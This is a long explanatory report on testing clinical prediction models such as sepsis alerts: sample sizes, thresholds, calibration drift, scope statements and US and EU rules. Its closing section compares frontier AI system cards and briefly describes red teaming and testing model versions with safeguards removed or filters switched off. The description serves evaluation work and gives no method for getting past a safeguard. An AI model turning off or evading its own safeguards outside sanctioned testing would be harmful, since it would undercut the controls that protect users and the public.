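| 100 | 3,300 | 0.82 to 1.21 | 0.76 to 0.84 | 50% to 70% |
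| 200 | 6,700 | 0.87 to 1.15 | 0.77 to 0.83 | 53% to 67% |
| 400 | 13,300 | 0.91 to 1.10 | 0.78 to 0.82 | 55% to 65% |

Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many cases. With 100 cases, the AUROC is fairly precise, but the sensitivity, which determines how many patients the hospital will miss, is still uncertain by 10 percentage points either way.

The calibration slope often needs the largest sample. For a new test of the ISARIC 4C model of deterioration in COVID-19, Riley and colleagues calculated that 423 patients would be enough for the O/E ratio, but that the slope would need 949, including 408 who deteriorated. They also simulated tests of a perfectly calibrated model, each with 100 patients. Among people with a predicted risk of 90%, the observed risk appeared to be anywhere from about 60% to 100%. A hospital with so few patients could easily adjust a model that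 needed no correction.

### Choosing a threshold from the workload

Suppose a hospital runs a model silently for six months, covering 6,700 encounters, 200 of them with sepsis. The hospital's response team can assess four new alerts a day, counting only the first alert in each encounter. The invented results below show what would have happened at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Encounters with an alert | New alerts per day | Sepsis cases flagged | Sensitivity | PPV |
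|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,340 | 7.4 | 150 | 75% | 11% |
| 20 | 670 | 3.7 | 120 | 60% | 18% |
| 30 | 270 | 1.5 | 70 | 35% | 26% |

A threshold of 20 fits the team's capacity on average. But if alerts arrive at random, the team will get more than four on about three days in ten, so it needs a rule for busy days. A threshold of 10 would flag 30 more septic patients but also produce 640 more false alerts, or about 21 for each extra septic patient.

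Capacity doesn't settle whether the alerts are worth answering. One way to judge this is net benefit, which subtracts a penalty for false alerts from the number of true ones:

Net benefit = (true alerts − w × false alerts) / encounters

The weight w is the harm of a false alert divided by the benefit of a true one. If clinicians would accept nine false alerts to find one septic patient, w is 1/9. The net benefit at a threshold of 20 is then (120 − 550/9) / 6,700, or 8.8 per 1,000 encounters. This is as good as finding 8.8 septic patients per 1,000 encounters with no false alerts. The net benefit is 2.7 at a threshold of 10 and 7.1 at a threshold of 30. Hiring more staff to answer the alerts at a threshold of 10 would therefore be a poor use of money at this hospital, unless its clinicians would accept many more than nine false alerts for each septic patient found.

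### Accepting, updating or rejecting the model

The hospital can accept the model if it ranks patients well and at least one threshold gives a workable number of alerts and an acceptable sensitivity. If the hospital will use the predicted risks themselves, those must also be accurate. The hospital should reject the model if no threshold works, or if a free score such as NEWS does as well on the same patients. If the ranking is good but the predicted risks are wrong, updating the model may be enough.

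The simplest update is recalibration. If a model predicts twice as many cases as occur, an analyst can multiply every patient's predicted odds by the same factor so that the predicted total matches the observed total. With a factor of 0.5, a predicted risk of 10% becomes 5.3% and one of 40% becomes 25%. If the predictions are also too extreme, the analyst can shrink their spread. Neither change alters the ranking of patients by predicted risk, so recalibration can't improve a poor AUROC.

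Luijken, Song and Groenwold (2022), in *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity*, recalibrated a model that predicts who will develop type 2 diabetes within six years. They tested it on 15,464 people from a medical examination programme at a Japanese hospital, where diabetes was less than a third as common as in the development data. The ratio of observed to expected cases was 0.47. After the researchers adjusted the baseline risk, it was 1.02, with an interval of 0.90 to 1.18. The paper reports an AUROC of 0.89 before the update and 0.87 after it, with the same confidence interval for both, 0.85 to 0.89. The 0.89 before the update may well be a misprint, since changing the baseline risk should not affect how the model ranks people by risk.

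The ratio of 1.02 is weak evidence that the updated model will work, because the researchers calculated it on the same people they used for the adjustment. Recalibrating a model almost guarantees a ratio close to 1 in the data used to recalibrate it. A hospital has to test the updated model on later patients to find out whether the correction holds.

Retraining changes more because it re-estimates each predictor's weight or rebuilds the model from local data. This can change how the model ranks patients, for better or worse. A small hospital that retrains on 50 cases risks fitting chance patterns, as the models built on small trauma samples did. The earlier results also no longer apply, because a retrained model is a different model. For example, updating the kidney-injury model with Michigan's patients improved its predictions for women there but not at the VA. Any update can shift the scores,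 so the hospital has to choose its threshold again.

### Whether local tests can replace external validation

Youssef and colleagues want hospitals to validate a model before every local deployment and regularly afterward, and they want this to replace external validation as the standard for judging models. Like Sperrin and colleagues, they object to datasets chosen for convenience. They also argue that a model that uses information about how a hospital delivers care should not be expected to work everywhere. If a readmission model did equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they write, one would have to ask how that was possible. Joseph Futoma and colleagues had made a related argument in 2020. In *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning in health care*, they argued that insisting on broad generalisability can cause researchers to overlook models that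 are useful in one place.

Van Calster and colleagues instead conclude from much the same evidence that, because performance varies, developers and validators should include many hospitals and measure the variation. *From bedside to bench* also calls external validation essential for any tool intended for use beyond the place that developed it. Van Calster and colleagues also recommend a local study before a hospital adopts a model, and monitoring afterwards, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether tests at other hospitals are still worth doing.

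A large hospital has strong reasons to rely on local tests. A hospital with 30,000 encounters a year and a sepsis rate of 3% collects 200 sepsis cases in less than three months, and a result from its own wards is more relevant than any average across hospitals. The hospital still needs outside evidence to decide which models to try, because silently testing every product on the market would be impractical.

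A hospital with 1,500 encounters a year would have about 45 cases a year and would need more than four years to reach 200. By then the model or the patients might have changed. Youssef and colleagues write that even small amounts of local data can be valuable for adapting a model, but they give no figure for how small. If this hospital observed 1.4 times as many cases as expected in its first year, the interval around that ratio would run from 1.05 to 1.87, so the model might be predicting nearly the right number of cases or little more than half of them.

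Results from other hospitals can narrow that range, but only if they agree with one another. Suppose a multi-site study found an average ratio of 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1 between hospitals in the logarithm of the ratio. Weighting this evidence and the local result by their precision gives an estimate of 1.11 for the small hospital, with an interval of 0.95 to 1.31. If the standard deviation between hospitals were 0.3, the estimate would be 1.31 and the interval 1.01 to 1.70, hardly better than the local data alone. A small hospital can therefore use evidence from other hospitals if the model performs consistently across them. For a model as variable as the first Epic sepsis model, it would have to collect its own cases, share the work with similar hospitals, or do without the model.

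Small hospitals may lack the staff for this work as well as the cases. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) describes an analysis led by Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota, based on 2,425 acute-care hospitals that answered a 2023 survey. About 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. Of the hospitals that used them, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy on local data and 44% had evaluated them for bias, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers*. So about 40% of all hospitals used models and had checked their accuracy locally, while about 25% used models without reporting such a check. The survey also covered models for billing and scheduling, so the share that had tested a sepsis or deterioration alert could be higher or lower.

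Better-funded hospitals that built their own models were more likely to evaluate them than hospitals that used models from outside developers. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* adds that evaluation was less common at rural hospitals, critical access hospitals (small hospitals far from any other) and hospitals serving deprived areas. A rule that every hospital must validate its own models would be hardest for these hospitals to meet. They still need multi-site studies that include small hospitals and report each site's result.

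### Why a local result expires

A local result describes the patients and care of a particular period, and both can change within weeks. The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported too many alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the alerts that the first Epic sepsis model generated at hospitals in four health systems, using a threshold of 6 and counting at most one alert per patient per day.

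| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before the first COVID-19 case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Part of the rise in the last column came from hospitals cancelling planned operations, which removed many low-risk patients. But if only patients without alerts had left, the number of alerts would have stayed at 953 a day and the share of patients with alerts would have risen to about 14%. The additional 410 alerts a day reflect sicker patients, many of them presumably with COVID-19. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so many of these alerts may have been correct. But they note that many hospitals had designed their sepsis response for bacterial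 infections, so it may not have suited patients with COVID-19.

Slower changes are harder to notice. Van Calster and colleagues describe kidney injury models that another team built from 2003 admissions to VA hospitals and tested on admissions up to 2012. The AUROC stayed at roughly 0.75, but all the models, from logistic regression to neural networks, increasingly overestimated risk. Kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% of admissions, even though patients were getting older and more of them had diabetes or a history of cancer.

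EuroSCORE, the heart surgery model, drifted further. Its ratio of observed to expected deaths fell from 0.73 in 2001 to 0.37 in 2011, an average fall of 6.6% a year. A perfectly calibrated model that drifted at this rate would have a ratio of 0.87 after two years, which is about the smallest error that a test with 200 cases can distinguish from chance. A hospital that repeated such a test every year could therefore miss the drift after the first year. It should plot successive results together, since a steady trend can show up before any single result is clearly wrong.

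### When the alerts change the outcomes

Once staff can see the alerts, a model that works well can appear to be failing. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without an alert, and the model flags 30 of those 50 along with 95 others. Staff respond to the alerts and prevent 15 of the 30 deteriorations.

| | Silent run | After staff respond to alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 50 | 35 |
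| Of these, patients the model flagged | 30 | 15 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 43% |
| PPV | 24% | 12% |
| O/E if the model predicted 50 cases | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The model and the patients are the same in both columns. An analyst who saw only the second column might conclude that the model had decayed and recalibrate it to predict lower risks. If the alert threshold stayed the same, fewer patients would trigger an alert, staff would miss chances to intervene, and more patients would deteriorate. Van Calster and colleagues note that nobody observes what would have happened without the intervention. Alerts can also bias the results in the opposite direction when they prompt the tests that lead to a diagnosis.

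The silent run is therefore the cleanest measurement a hospital will get, and the hospital should keep the data. Later, it could withhold alerts for a random sample of patients and compare them with the rest, although clinicians may reasonably object to hiding warnings they believe in. It could more easily track the outcome it hoped to improve, such as deaths among all septic patients. This would show whether patients are doing better, but not whether the model is the reason.

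### Deciding when to test again

A fixed date is a poor trigger on its own. A yearly test would have come too late in April 2020, and at a small hospital it would have too few cases to detect anything but a gross error. These changes are better reasons to retest:

| Trigger | How the hospital finds out | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The share of patients with an alert rises or falls by half | A weekly count, which needs no outcome labels | Recent alerts, by chart review; pause them if staff can't keep up |
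| New laboratory equipment, order codes or record software | Notice from the laboratory or IT department | The model's inputs before and after the change, then calibration |
| A new, recalibrated or retrained version of the model | Notice from the vendor or the hospital's analysts | Everything, starting with a silent run |
| A unit opens or closes, or the hospital starts admitting different patients | The hospital's own planning | Sensitivity, PPV and alert volume among the patients affected |
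| A new treatment or a new response to alerts | Clinical leaders | Calibration, allowing for the effect of the alerts |
| Another 200 outcomes since the last test | A running count | Calibration, sensitivity and the threshold |

The cut-off of one half in the first row is a judgement, but it would have worked in 2020. In the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 cases, the share of patients with an alert at the 24 hospitals stayed at 9% or 10%. It reached 15% in the third week after the first case, about a week before Michigan's pause. The total number of alerts had risen by only about a tenth by then, so a trigger based on that total would have reacted later. A single hospital's count fluctuates more than the total for 24, and a small hospital might need to average over several weeks.

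These triggers apply to the model as a whole, but a model can also check whether each patient's data resemble its development data. COMPOSER, a sepsis model from the University of California San Diego, uses a method called conformal prediction to calculate how unusual a new patient's data are compared with a stored set of patients from its development data. If the data are too unusual, because of an error, missing measurements or an unfamiliar kind of patient, the software labels the case indeterminate and gives no risk score.

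Supreeth Shashikumar and colleagues, who developed the sepsis model COMPOSER, reported in 2021 on 515,720 patients from emergency departments and intensive care units in two American health systems. The AUROC was between 0.925 and 0.953 across six groups of patients. COMPOSER gave no score about 20% of the time for patients without sepsis and 8% of the time for patients with it. Readers need both the AUROC and the share of cases left unscored, because a model can raise its AUROC by leaving difficult cases unscored. A hospital also needs a plan for patients without a score, some of whom will have sepsis.

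A check for unfamiliar data can't detect when patients who resemble earlier ones start having different outcomes. When heart surgery became safer, for example, EuroSCORE kept predicting the old death rates. The check would have let most of those predictions through, and only comparing them with actual deaths could show that they were wrong.

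## Writing the scope statement

The scope statement records what a result covered. Without this record, a hospital can't tell when the result no longer applies. The statement has ten fields, and each can change a hospital's purchasing decision.

| Field | What to write | Decision it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use and user | The decision the model informs, who makes it and what they do after an alert | Whether to buy an alert, a watchlist or nothing |
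| Outcome and timing | The definition, time zero, the horizon, and whether results count stays or scores | Whether the model looks for the patients the hospital wants to find |
| Patients | Who was in the test, who was left out, and how many of those had the outcome | Which patients need another safeguard |
| Hospitals | Type, country, dates and how common the outcome was | Which site's result to plan around |
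| Required inputs | The data the model needs and how soon they reach the record | Whether to speed up the laboratory first |
| Version and tuning | The exact version, and whose records the developer or hospital tuned it on | How much of the analysts' time to budget |
| Threshold | The score that raises an alert, and how the hospital chose it | How many staff to assign |
| Performance | Ranking, sensitivity, PPV and calibration at each site, and the range to expect at a new one | Whether to insist on a trial period |
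| Known failures | Conditions in which the model fell short, including any the developer warns about | Which uses to forbid |
| Expiry | A date, and the events that end the statement sooner | When to pay for the next test |

Reading the outcome and the inputs together can expose a flaw that isn't visible in either field alone. Farooq, in *stratum-eval*, filled in a similar card for a demonstration sepsis model built on 140 intensive-care stays. Parts of it are worth copying. The card expires on June 1, 2027, or sooner if anyone retrains the model, the Sepsis-3 criteria change or the hospital changes its rules for admission to intensive care. It sets the acceptable share of missed cases at 15% and notes that the model missed 3 of the 7 septic men in the test.

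According to the card, the model is meant to predict the onset of sepsis within 24 hours. The accompanying code counts a patient as septic if they received a broad-spectrum antibiotic and had either high creatinine (a sign of kidney trouble) or reduced consciousness in the first 24 hours. The model's inputs include creatinine and consciousness from the same 24 hours, so they already show whether the patient meets one of the two criteria. Its AUROC of 0.905 is therefore poor evidence that it can predict sepsis. Farooq calls the exercise a proof of concept and warns about the small sample, but a buyer who checked only that every field on the card was filled in would have missed this larger problem.

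### Sorting conditions into four classes

The ten fields describe only tested conditions. A buyer also needs to know about untested ones, so the statement should list the conditions a hospital is likely to meet and put each into one of four classes. Classifying them requires a standard, because no PPV is adequate in itself. Suppose a hospital wants to flag 60% of septic patients and will accept up to nine false alerts for each true one, or a PPV of at least 10%.

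| Class | When a condition belongs in it | What the hospital can do |
|---|---|---|
| Tested and adequate | A test under this condition met the standard by more than its margin of error | Use the model and monitor it |
| Inferred from similar sites | Several comparable sites met the standard, and no known difference gives reason for doubt | Run it silently, then decide |
| Untested | There is no result, or the results are too few or too imprecise | Treat any use as research |
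| Known to fail | A test fell short of the standard by more than its margin of error | Do not use the model this way |

A small test often provides too little evidence to reclassify a condition. If 18 of 120 alerts are correct, the PPV is 15%, but the 95% confidence interval is 9% to 21%, which includes values below the standard. If 72 of 480 are correct, the PPV is still 15%, but the interval narrows to 12% to 18%. The whole interval now meets the standard, so the condition can be called tested and adequate. If only 29 of 480 are correct, the interval is 4% to 8%, entirely below the standard, and the model is known to fail in that condition.

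Results from elsewhere can move a condition from "untested" to "inferred", but good results from one site are not enough. About five sites is a reasonable minimum, the number at which Cochrane starts to encourage prediction intervals. Only a test under that condition can make it "tested and adequate".

Hospital staff should be able to lower a condition's class by reasoning alone, but they should not raise it without data. If the hospital's laboratory takes six hours to return a blood count, they can move that condition from inferred to untested without waiting for data. A plausible argument that the model ought to work should lead only to a silent run. Raising a class requires more evidence because an unjustified launch can harm patients, while an unnecessary silent run takes some months of an analyst's time.

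After a new version or a retuning, every condition in the scope statement becomes untested or inferred again, including those where the model failed. Poor results for Epic's first sepsis model therefore don't show that the second fails too, and good results for the second don't change the findings about the first.

### A worked statement for Epic's second sepsis model

Complete examples of such documents are rare. *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models*, by Lu, Callahan and colleagues, reviewed 15 guidelines on what to report about a model. Only five included an example with every item filled in for a single model, and a health system had deployed only one of those five models.

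The statement below covers version 2 of Epic's model as of December 2026. Unless it names another source, its figures come from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use and user | Prompts a nurse or doctor to assess an adult for sepsis, once per stay. No alert does not mean no sepsis. |
| Outcome and timing | Sepsis-3: a culture, at least two doses of antibiotics, and a rise of two points or more in an organ failure score. Time zero is the first moment the patient met all the criteria. An alert at any earlier point in the stay counts as correct. |
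| Patients | 227,091 encounters of people aged 18 or over in emergency departments or hospital beds, 7,401 with sepsis. Excludes patients who became septic in the first hour without a blood count (10% to 30% of septic encounters) and those who became septic, went home or died before the first score. |
| Hospitals | Two academic referral centres, one safety-net hospital and one group of six academic and community hospitals, all in the United States, between August 2023 and March 2025. Sepsis in 1.8% to 6.4% of encounters after exclusions. |
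| Required inputs | A live feed from the Epic record, with a new score every 15 minutes. A complete blood count before anyone uses a score from the first hour. Epic to supply the full list of inputs. |
| Version and tuning | Version 2, released in 2022, tuned at each site on its own past inpatients. |
| Threshold | The score that flagged 60% of septic encounters: 14 at Michigan, 29 in Oregon, 35 at MetroHealth, 37 at Emory. Each hospital must find its own. |
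| Performance | AUROC 0.82 to 0.92; 95% prediction interval for a fifth health system 0.62 to 0.97. PPV 13% to 26%. Median warning before onset 1.9 to 10.3 hours. Alerts were live, which may have affected all of these. Treat scores as a ranking until a local test has checked calibration. |
| Known failures | Three, in the table of conditions. |
| Expiry | March 2027, or earlier if the version, the tuning, the laboratory equipment or the patients change. |

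The expiry date, two years after the last patient in the data, is a judgement. A model drifting as fast as EuroSCORE would take roughly that long to develop an error that a test with 200 cases could detect, but a sepsis model could drift faster or slower.

The conditions below use the standard of 60% sensitivity and a PPV of at least 10%. The evidence includes the separate studies at Tufts and Mass General Brigham.

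| Condition | Class | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The four health systems, one assessment per stay | Tested and adequate | PPV of 13% to 26%, with narrow margins of error |
| The three Tufts hospitals, one assessment per stay, no tuning | Tested and adequate | 62% of included septic patients flagged, PPV of 14.5% |
| Another large American health system that tunes the model and sets its own threshold | Inferred | Per-stay AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 across six health systems |
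| Children, small rural hospitals, hospitals outside the United States | Untested | No separate results in these studies |
| A nurse answers every alert, and only sepsis within 12 hours counts | Known to fail | PPV of 3% to 5% at all four health systems |
| Michigan adopts Emory's threshold of 37 | Known to fail | Michigan had to go down to 14 to flag 60% |
| Sepsis in the first hour, before a blood count | Known to fail | Epic advises against using these scores because they varied too much in its own tests |

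The same four health systems can pass for one intended use and fail for another, so readers can't tell which result applies if the scope statement omits the intended use.

The Tufts entry is the least secure of the entries that pass. Its sensitivity drops to 56% if patients whose first score came at the onset of sepsis count as missed. A hospital that strictly required 60% would then have to lower the threshold and check the PPV again.

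### What a buyer gains over "validated, AUROC 0.82 to 0.92"

That phrase is accurate but of little use to a hospital for planning. Suppose a hospital has 20,000 encounters a year that fit the study's criteria, 700 of them with sepsis. If the model flagged 60% of the 700 with the specificity measured at MetroHealth, staff would see about 3 new alerts a day. With Michigan's specificity, they would see about 10. An existing rapid response team might fit 3 alerts a day into its shift, but 10 would probably require new posts. A referral centre should plan for something close to Michigan's figure, and its managers can learn this from the entry for hospitals.

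The scope statement's entry for patients changes what the hospital promises its staff. If the septic patients whom the study excluded in the first hour are counted, a threshold described as catching 60% of septic patients would have caught between 42% and 54%. An emergency department whose sickest patients arrive septic therefore still needs a nurse to screen them at the door, whatever the model's AUROC.

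Warning time affects how useful an alert is. The median correct alert came 1.9 hours before onset at Emory, compared with 10.3 hours in Oregon. A hospital that typically takes two hours to assess a patient and give antibiotics would gain much less from Emory's alerts than from Oregon's, even though Emory's AUROC was higher.

Because the lower end of the prediction interval is 0.62, a buyer has good reason to ask for the right to cancel the contract after a silent run. A buyer who saw only "0.82 to 0.92" would probably take 0.82 as the worst case and sign without that right.

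### What guidelines and regulations already ask for

Lu's team merged the requests in the 15 guidelines into a list of 220 distinct items. Only 12 items appeared in ten or more of the guidelines, and 77 appeared in just one. Four reviewers compared the list with Epic's own documents for 12 widely used models, as they stood in March 2021. The documents for each model covered a median of 39% of the items, with a range of 31% to 47%.

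The 39% is less bad than it sounds, because some of the guidelines were written for clinical trials and few people would read a document that answered 220 questions. The specific omissions matter more. The documents consistently gave the outcome definition, the AUROC, the internal validation and the intended use, but half or fewer reported items such as external validation, margins of error or how the model handled missing data. Results by sex, race and ethnicity were also often missing. These figures describe only Epic's documents in 2021, which the company updated after the researchers sent their findings.

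The first sepsis model was among the 12. Its document defined the outcome, but the model still performed worse than expected at Michigan. Disclosing a definition helps only if readers can understand its implications.

Newer guidelines and several legal requirements cover parts of the same ground.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Closest to a scope statement in | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
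| TRIPOD+AI | Voluntary, though journals can require it | Patients, setting, dates, outcome, performance | Describes a study, with no expiry |
| PROBAST+AI | Voluntary | Whether a study fits the reader's own question | Rates studies; asks nothing of vendors |
| FDA intended-use statement | Binding for software that the agency reviews as a device | Use, user and setting | Says little about variation between hospitals |
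| US source attributes | In force until December 28, 2026 | Use, patients, validation, maintenance | Developers could leave the external evidence blank |
| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 13 | Not yet applicable to AI in medical devices | Performance, known risks, inputs, lifetime | No requirement for results by site |

TRIPOD+AI, which Gary Collins and colleagues published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for reporting prediction studies. The four-system study followed it, which is one reason the study's published numbers could fill most of the worked statement. But the checklist only governs what a study reports, so an author can comply by stating that a test was not done. Farooq's completed checklist marks validation as partly done and explains that there was no external validation.

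Readers of prediction model studies can use PROBAST+AI, a 2025 update of PROBAST, to judge how likely a study's methods are to have biased the result, and whether its patients, predictors and outcome match their own question. A hospital could use the second judgement to decide which conditions count as inferred, though it would have to repeat the assessment for every product it considers.

The FDA's approach is narrower and has legal force. On April 2, 2024, the agency authorised Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore as a prescription device (FDA, 2024). The device uses 22 measurements to assess the risk that a patient in the emergency department or hospital has sepsis or will progress to it within 24 hours (MDedge, *FDA Approves AI Diagnostic Tool for Early Sepsis Detection*). The FDA's definition of this type of device rules out using it as the sole basis for judging whether a patient has sepsis,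 or to monitor a patient's response to treatment (reproduced in Innolitics, *Sepsis ImmunoScore*). The product sorts patients into risk categories and "is not an alert system" (CLP, *Software for Rapid Sepsis Diagnosis Gets FDA De Novo Marketing Authorization*).

These limits specify what a hospital must not do with the product, which the word "validated" does not. They don't cover how much accuracy varied between hospitals or which threshold suits the hospital's staff. Many prediction tools inside electronic records also fall outside the FDA's device review (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026).

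For those tools, the nearest American equivalent of a scope statement has been a list of 31 "source attributes". Since January 2025, developers of certified health record software have had to provide these attributes for each predictive tool they supply. The attributes include the intended patients and users, situations that call for caution, how relevant the training data are to the place of use, and how the developer monitors the tool. *Decision support interventions* (2024) gives the full text of the regulation, which The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records.

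The regulation let developers mark some of its 31 attributes as unavailable, including the 11 that a new hospital needs most. These are all four attributes on the external validation process, along with those on results and fairness in external data, evidence about patient outcomes, results and fairness in local data, and the schedule for updates. The regulation also did not require developers to state the threshold, time zero or the unit of counting. A developer could have filled in the attribute for validity in external data with "AUROC 0.82 to 0.92".

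The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification program, has issued a rule called HTI-5 that repeals even this list. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* gives the main effective date as December 28, 2026. Pennic (2026) explains in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that developers will no longer have to display the attributes, keep them up to date or manage the risks of their predictive tools. ONC had proposed removing 34 of the program's 60 criteria, according to a letter from the California Attorney General (2026) that compared the attributes to a nutrition label. The final rule removes 14, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, but it still repeals the attributes.

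Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC justified the repeal on the grounds that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for federal rules against discrimination. A large majority of public comments opposed the repeal, and some commenters argued that the real readers were hospitals' purchasing and safety teams. The regulation supports this argument because it required access for "a limited set of identified users". The fact that clinicians rarely opened the cards is therefore weak evidence that the cards had no use. ONC's cost argument is harder to assess because the estimated saving of $1.55 billion covers the whole rule.

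The EU's AI Act comes closest to the ten fields. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions stating the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances that could change that accuracy, the input data it needs, and its expected lifetime and maintenance. Where appropriate, the instructions must also state its performance for particular groups of people. Article 10 requires the data to reflect the geographical and functional setting of the intended use, as far as that use requires. A provider could still satisfy Article 13 with one average accuracy figure for all hospitals.

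Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties start in August 2027 for AI in medical devices, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year. A hospital that buys such a device in 2026 therefore has to ask for the information itself, as American hospitals will soon have to do.

### Do narrow statements shift liability to hospitals?

A vendor that lists four tested health systems and calls everything else untested can say it gave fair warning if a patient is harmed at a hospital outside those systems. Hospitals might reasonably prefer a broad claim that they could use against the vendor later.

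Broad claims protect hospitals less than they seem to. Epic raised its conditions about tuning and thresholds in reply to the Michigan results, too late for existing customers to negotiate over them. If a written scope statement had included these conditions, hospitals could have seen them before buying and asked for a lower price or help with the tuning.

A hospital can also make the statement contractually binding. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 attributes into the purchase agreement and requiring them again with every update. The contract could also require the vendor to guarantee the results for every condition it lists as tested and adequate, and to pay for a silent run for any condition where it has only inferred the model's performance. A third clause, modeled on the icing rules for aircraft, could require a vendor that excludes patients without a blood count to show on screen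 that those patients have no score.

Large health systems may be able to negotiate such terms, but a small rural hospital has little bargaining power and often no analyst to run the test. An accurate "untested" label may leave it to choose between giving up the model and using it at its own risk. A cautious vendor also has an incentive to label nearly everything untested. Buyers can counter this by asking for the results behind each label, but small hospitals would need a regulator or a shared testing service to correct the imbalance in bargaining power.

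### Can a new hospital ever match the tested ones?

No two hospitals have the same patients, laboratories and practices. If "untested" is read strictly, every condition at every new hospital counts as untested, and the scope statement would give every buyer the same information.

But a hospital only has to match in the respects that affect the model. For version 2 of the sepsis model, the published results suggest four: how complicated the cases are, what share of sepsis begins in the emergency department, how soon a blood count comes back, and whether the hospital has tuned the model. A community hospital where 70% of sepsis cases begin in the emergency department resembles Emory in the respect that seems to matter most, even if its patients differ in age and race.

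Including more sites also narrows the range. With Tufts and Mass General Brigham added to the four health systems, the same calculation gives a prediction interval for the AUROC of 0.74 to 0.95. The interval is only approximate because the studies differ in their definitions and tuning. Still, a lower bound of 0.74 would justify a silent run at a hospital that might have refused one at 0.62.

The weakness in this reply is that the short list comes from differences researchers happened to record at a few sites. Few people would have thought to list the scanners that the hip fracture network relied on. A hospital could match on every item and still differ in something important that the list omits. "Inferred" should therefore lead to a silent run before any live alerts, however close the match appears.

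## What frontier model evaluations leave unsaid about their scope

A sepsis model produces one score, which a hospital can check against one outcome. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, can write software, answer a patient's questions or help plan an experiment. No single test covers all of these uses, so the developer chooses which to test and under what conditions. Most readers still see the results as short claims such as "64.7 on a medical benchmark". They need much the same information to use that number as a hospital needs to use "AUROC 0.76 to 0.83".

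### How developers test a model before release

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two versions of its Claude model, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes the usual evaluation steps. During training, the company saves copies of the model, called snapshots. It also makes a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, because refusing dangerous questions can make a model seem less capable than it is. Staff run automated tests, such as sets of questions with known answers. In red teaming, experts try to get dangerous help from the model, and in uplift trials, researchers measure how much more people can do with the model's help. Outside organisations also test some versions.

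Anthropic then compares the results with its risk thresholds. One threshold is whether the model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The company decides which safeguards to apply, releases the model and publishes a system card, which describes the tests, the results and the decision.

All of these results depend on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, attempts and tuning that testers use to bring out what a model can do. Hospital tests have no close counterpart, because a sepsis model takes fixed inputs and returns a number. The results also depend on safeguards. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the numbers a model learns in training, but different safeguards. The public gets Fable 5.1, which blocks some biology and cybersecurity tasks, while vetted organisations can apply for Mythos 5.1, which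 blocks fewer.

System cards also go out of date quickly. Anthropic published this one on September 1, 2026, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next versions ten weeks later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on September 3, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on November 17. Each September card therefore described its developer's newest model for less than three months. If a new version turns every tested condition back into an inferred or untested one, as it should for a sepsis model, the results in those cards don't count as tests of the newer versions.

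### Three evaluations side by side

The table compares one evaluation from each September card with one from an outside evaluator. The third column comes from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), which summarizes a longer technical report. SecureBio tests AI models for biological risks. Anthropic and SecureBio both used the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about laboratory virology, many with images. OpenAI's HealthBench Professional grades written answers to the kinds of requests clinicians make. "Not stated" means the developer's section on that test omits the item.

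| | Anthropic, virology test | OpenAI, HealthBench Professional | SecureBio, virology test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 0.58 | 64.7 out of 100 | About 61% |
| Model version | Mythos 5.1, but unclear which snapshot | GPT-6 Astra, no snapshot named | An early pre-release variant of GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Tools and reasoning effort | Not stated | Not stated | Not in the summary |
| Attempts | Average over several trials, number not stated | Not stated | At least 10 runs |
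| Safeguards | Possibly removed | Not stated | Biology filters off, refused questions left out of the score |
| Language | Not stated | Not stated | Not in the summary |
| User skill | No user; experts averaged 0.22 | No user | No user; experts scored 21.6% |
| Setting | Exam questions | Written requests | Exam questions |
| Claim drawn | With other tests, supports the view that the model may give significant help with known weapons | Highest score of the five OpenAI models compared | Strong, but no consistent improvement across biology |

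Some of this reporting is better than what hospitals got with their first sepsis models. OpenAI explains that longer answers have more chances to satisfy the grading criteria, so it subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, which lowers its score from 68.2 to 64.7. On the older, general HealthBench test, GPT-5.6 Terra leads Astra by 58.7 to 56.9 before the adjustment, but Astra leads by 58.3 to 57.0 after it. OpenAI published the formula and both sets of scores, so readers who disagree with the adjustment can undo it. In its dated change log, the company disclosed on September 22 that it had corrected Astra's HealthBench scores after finding a misconfiguration.

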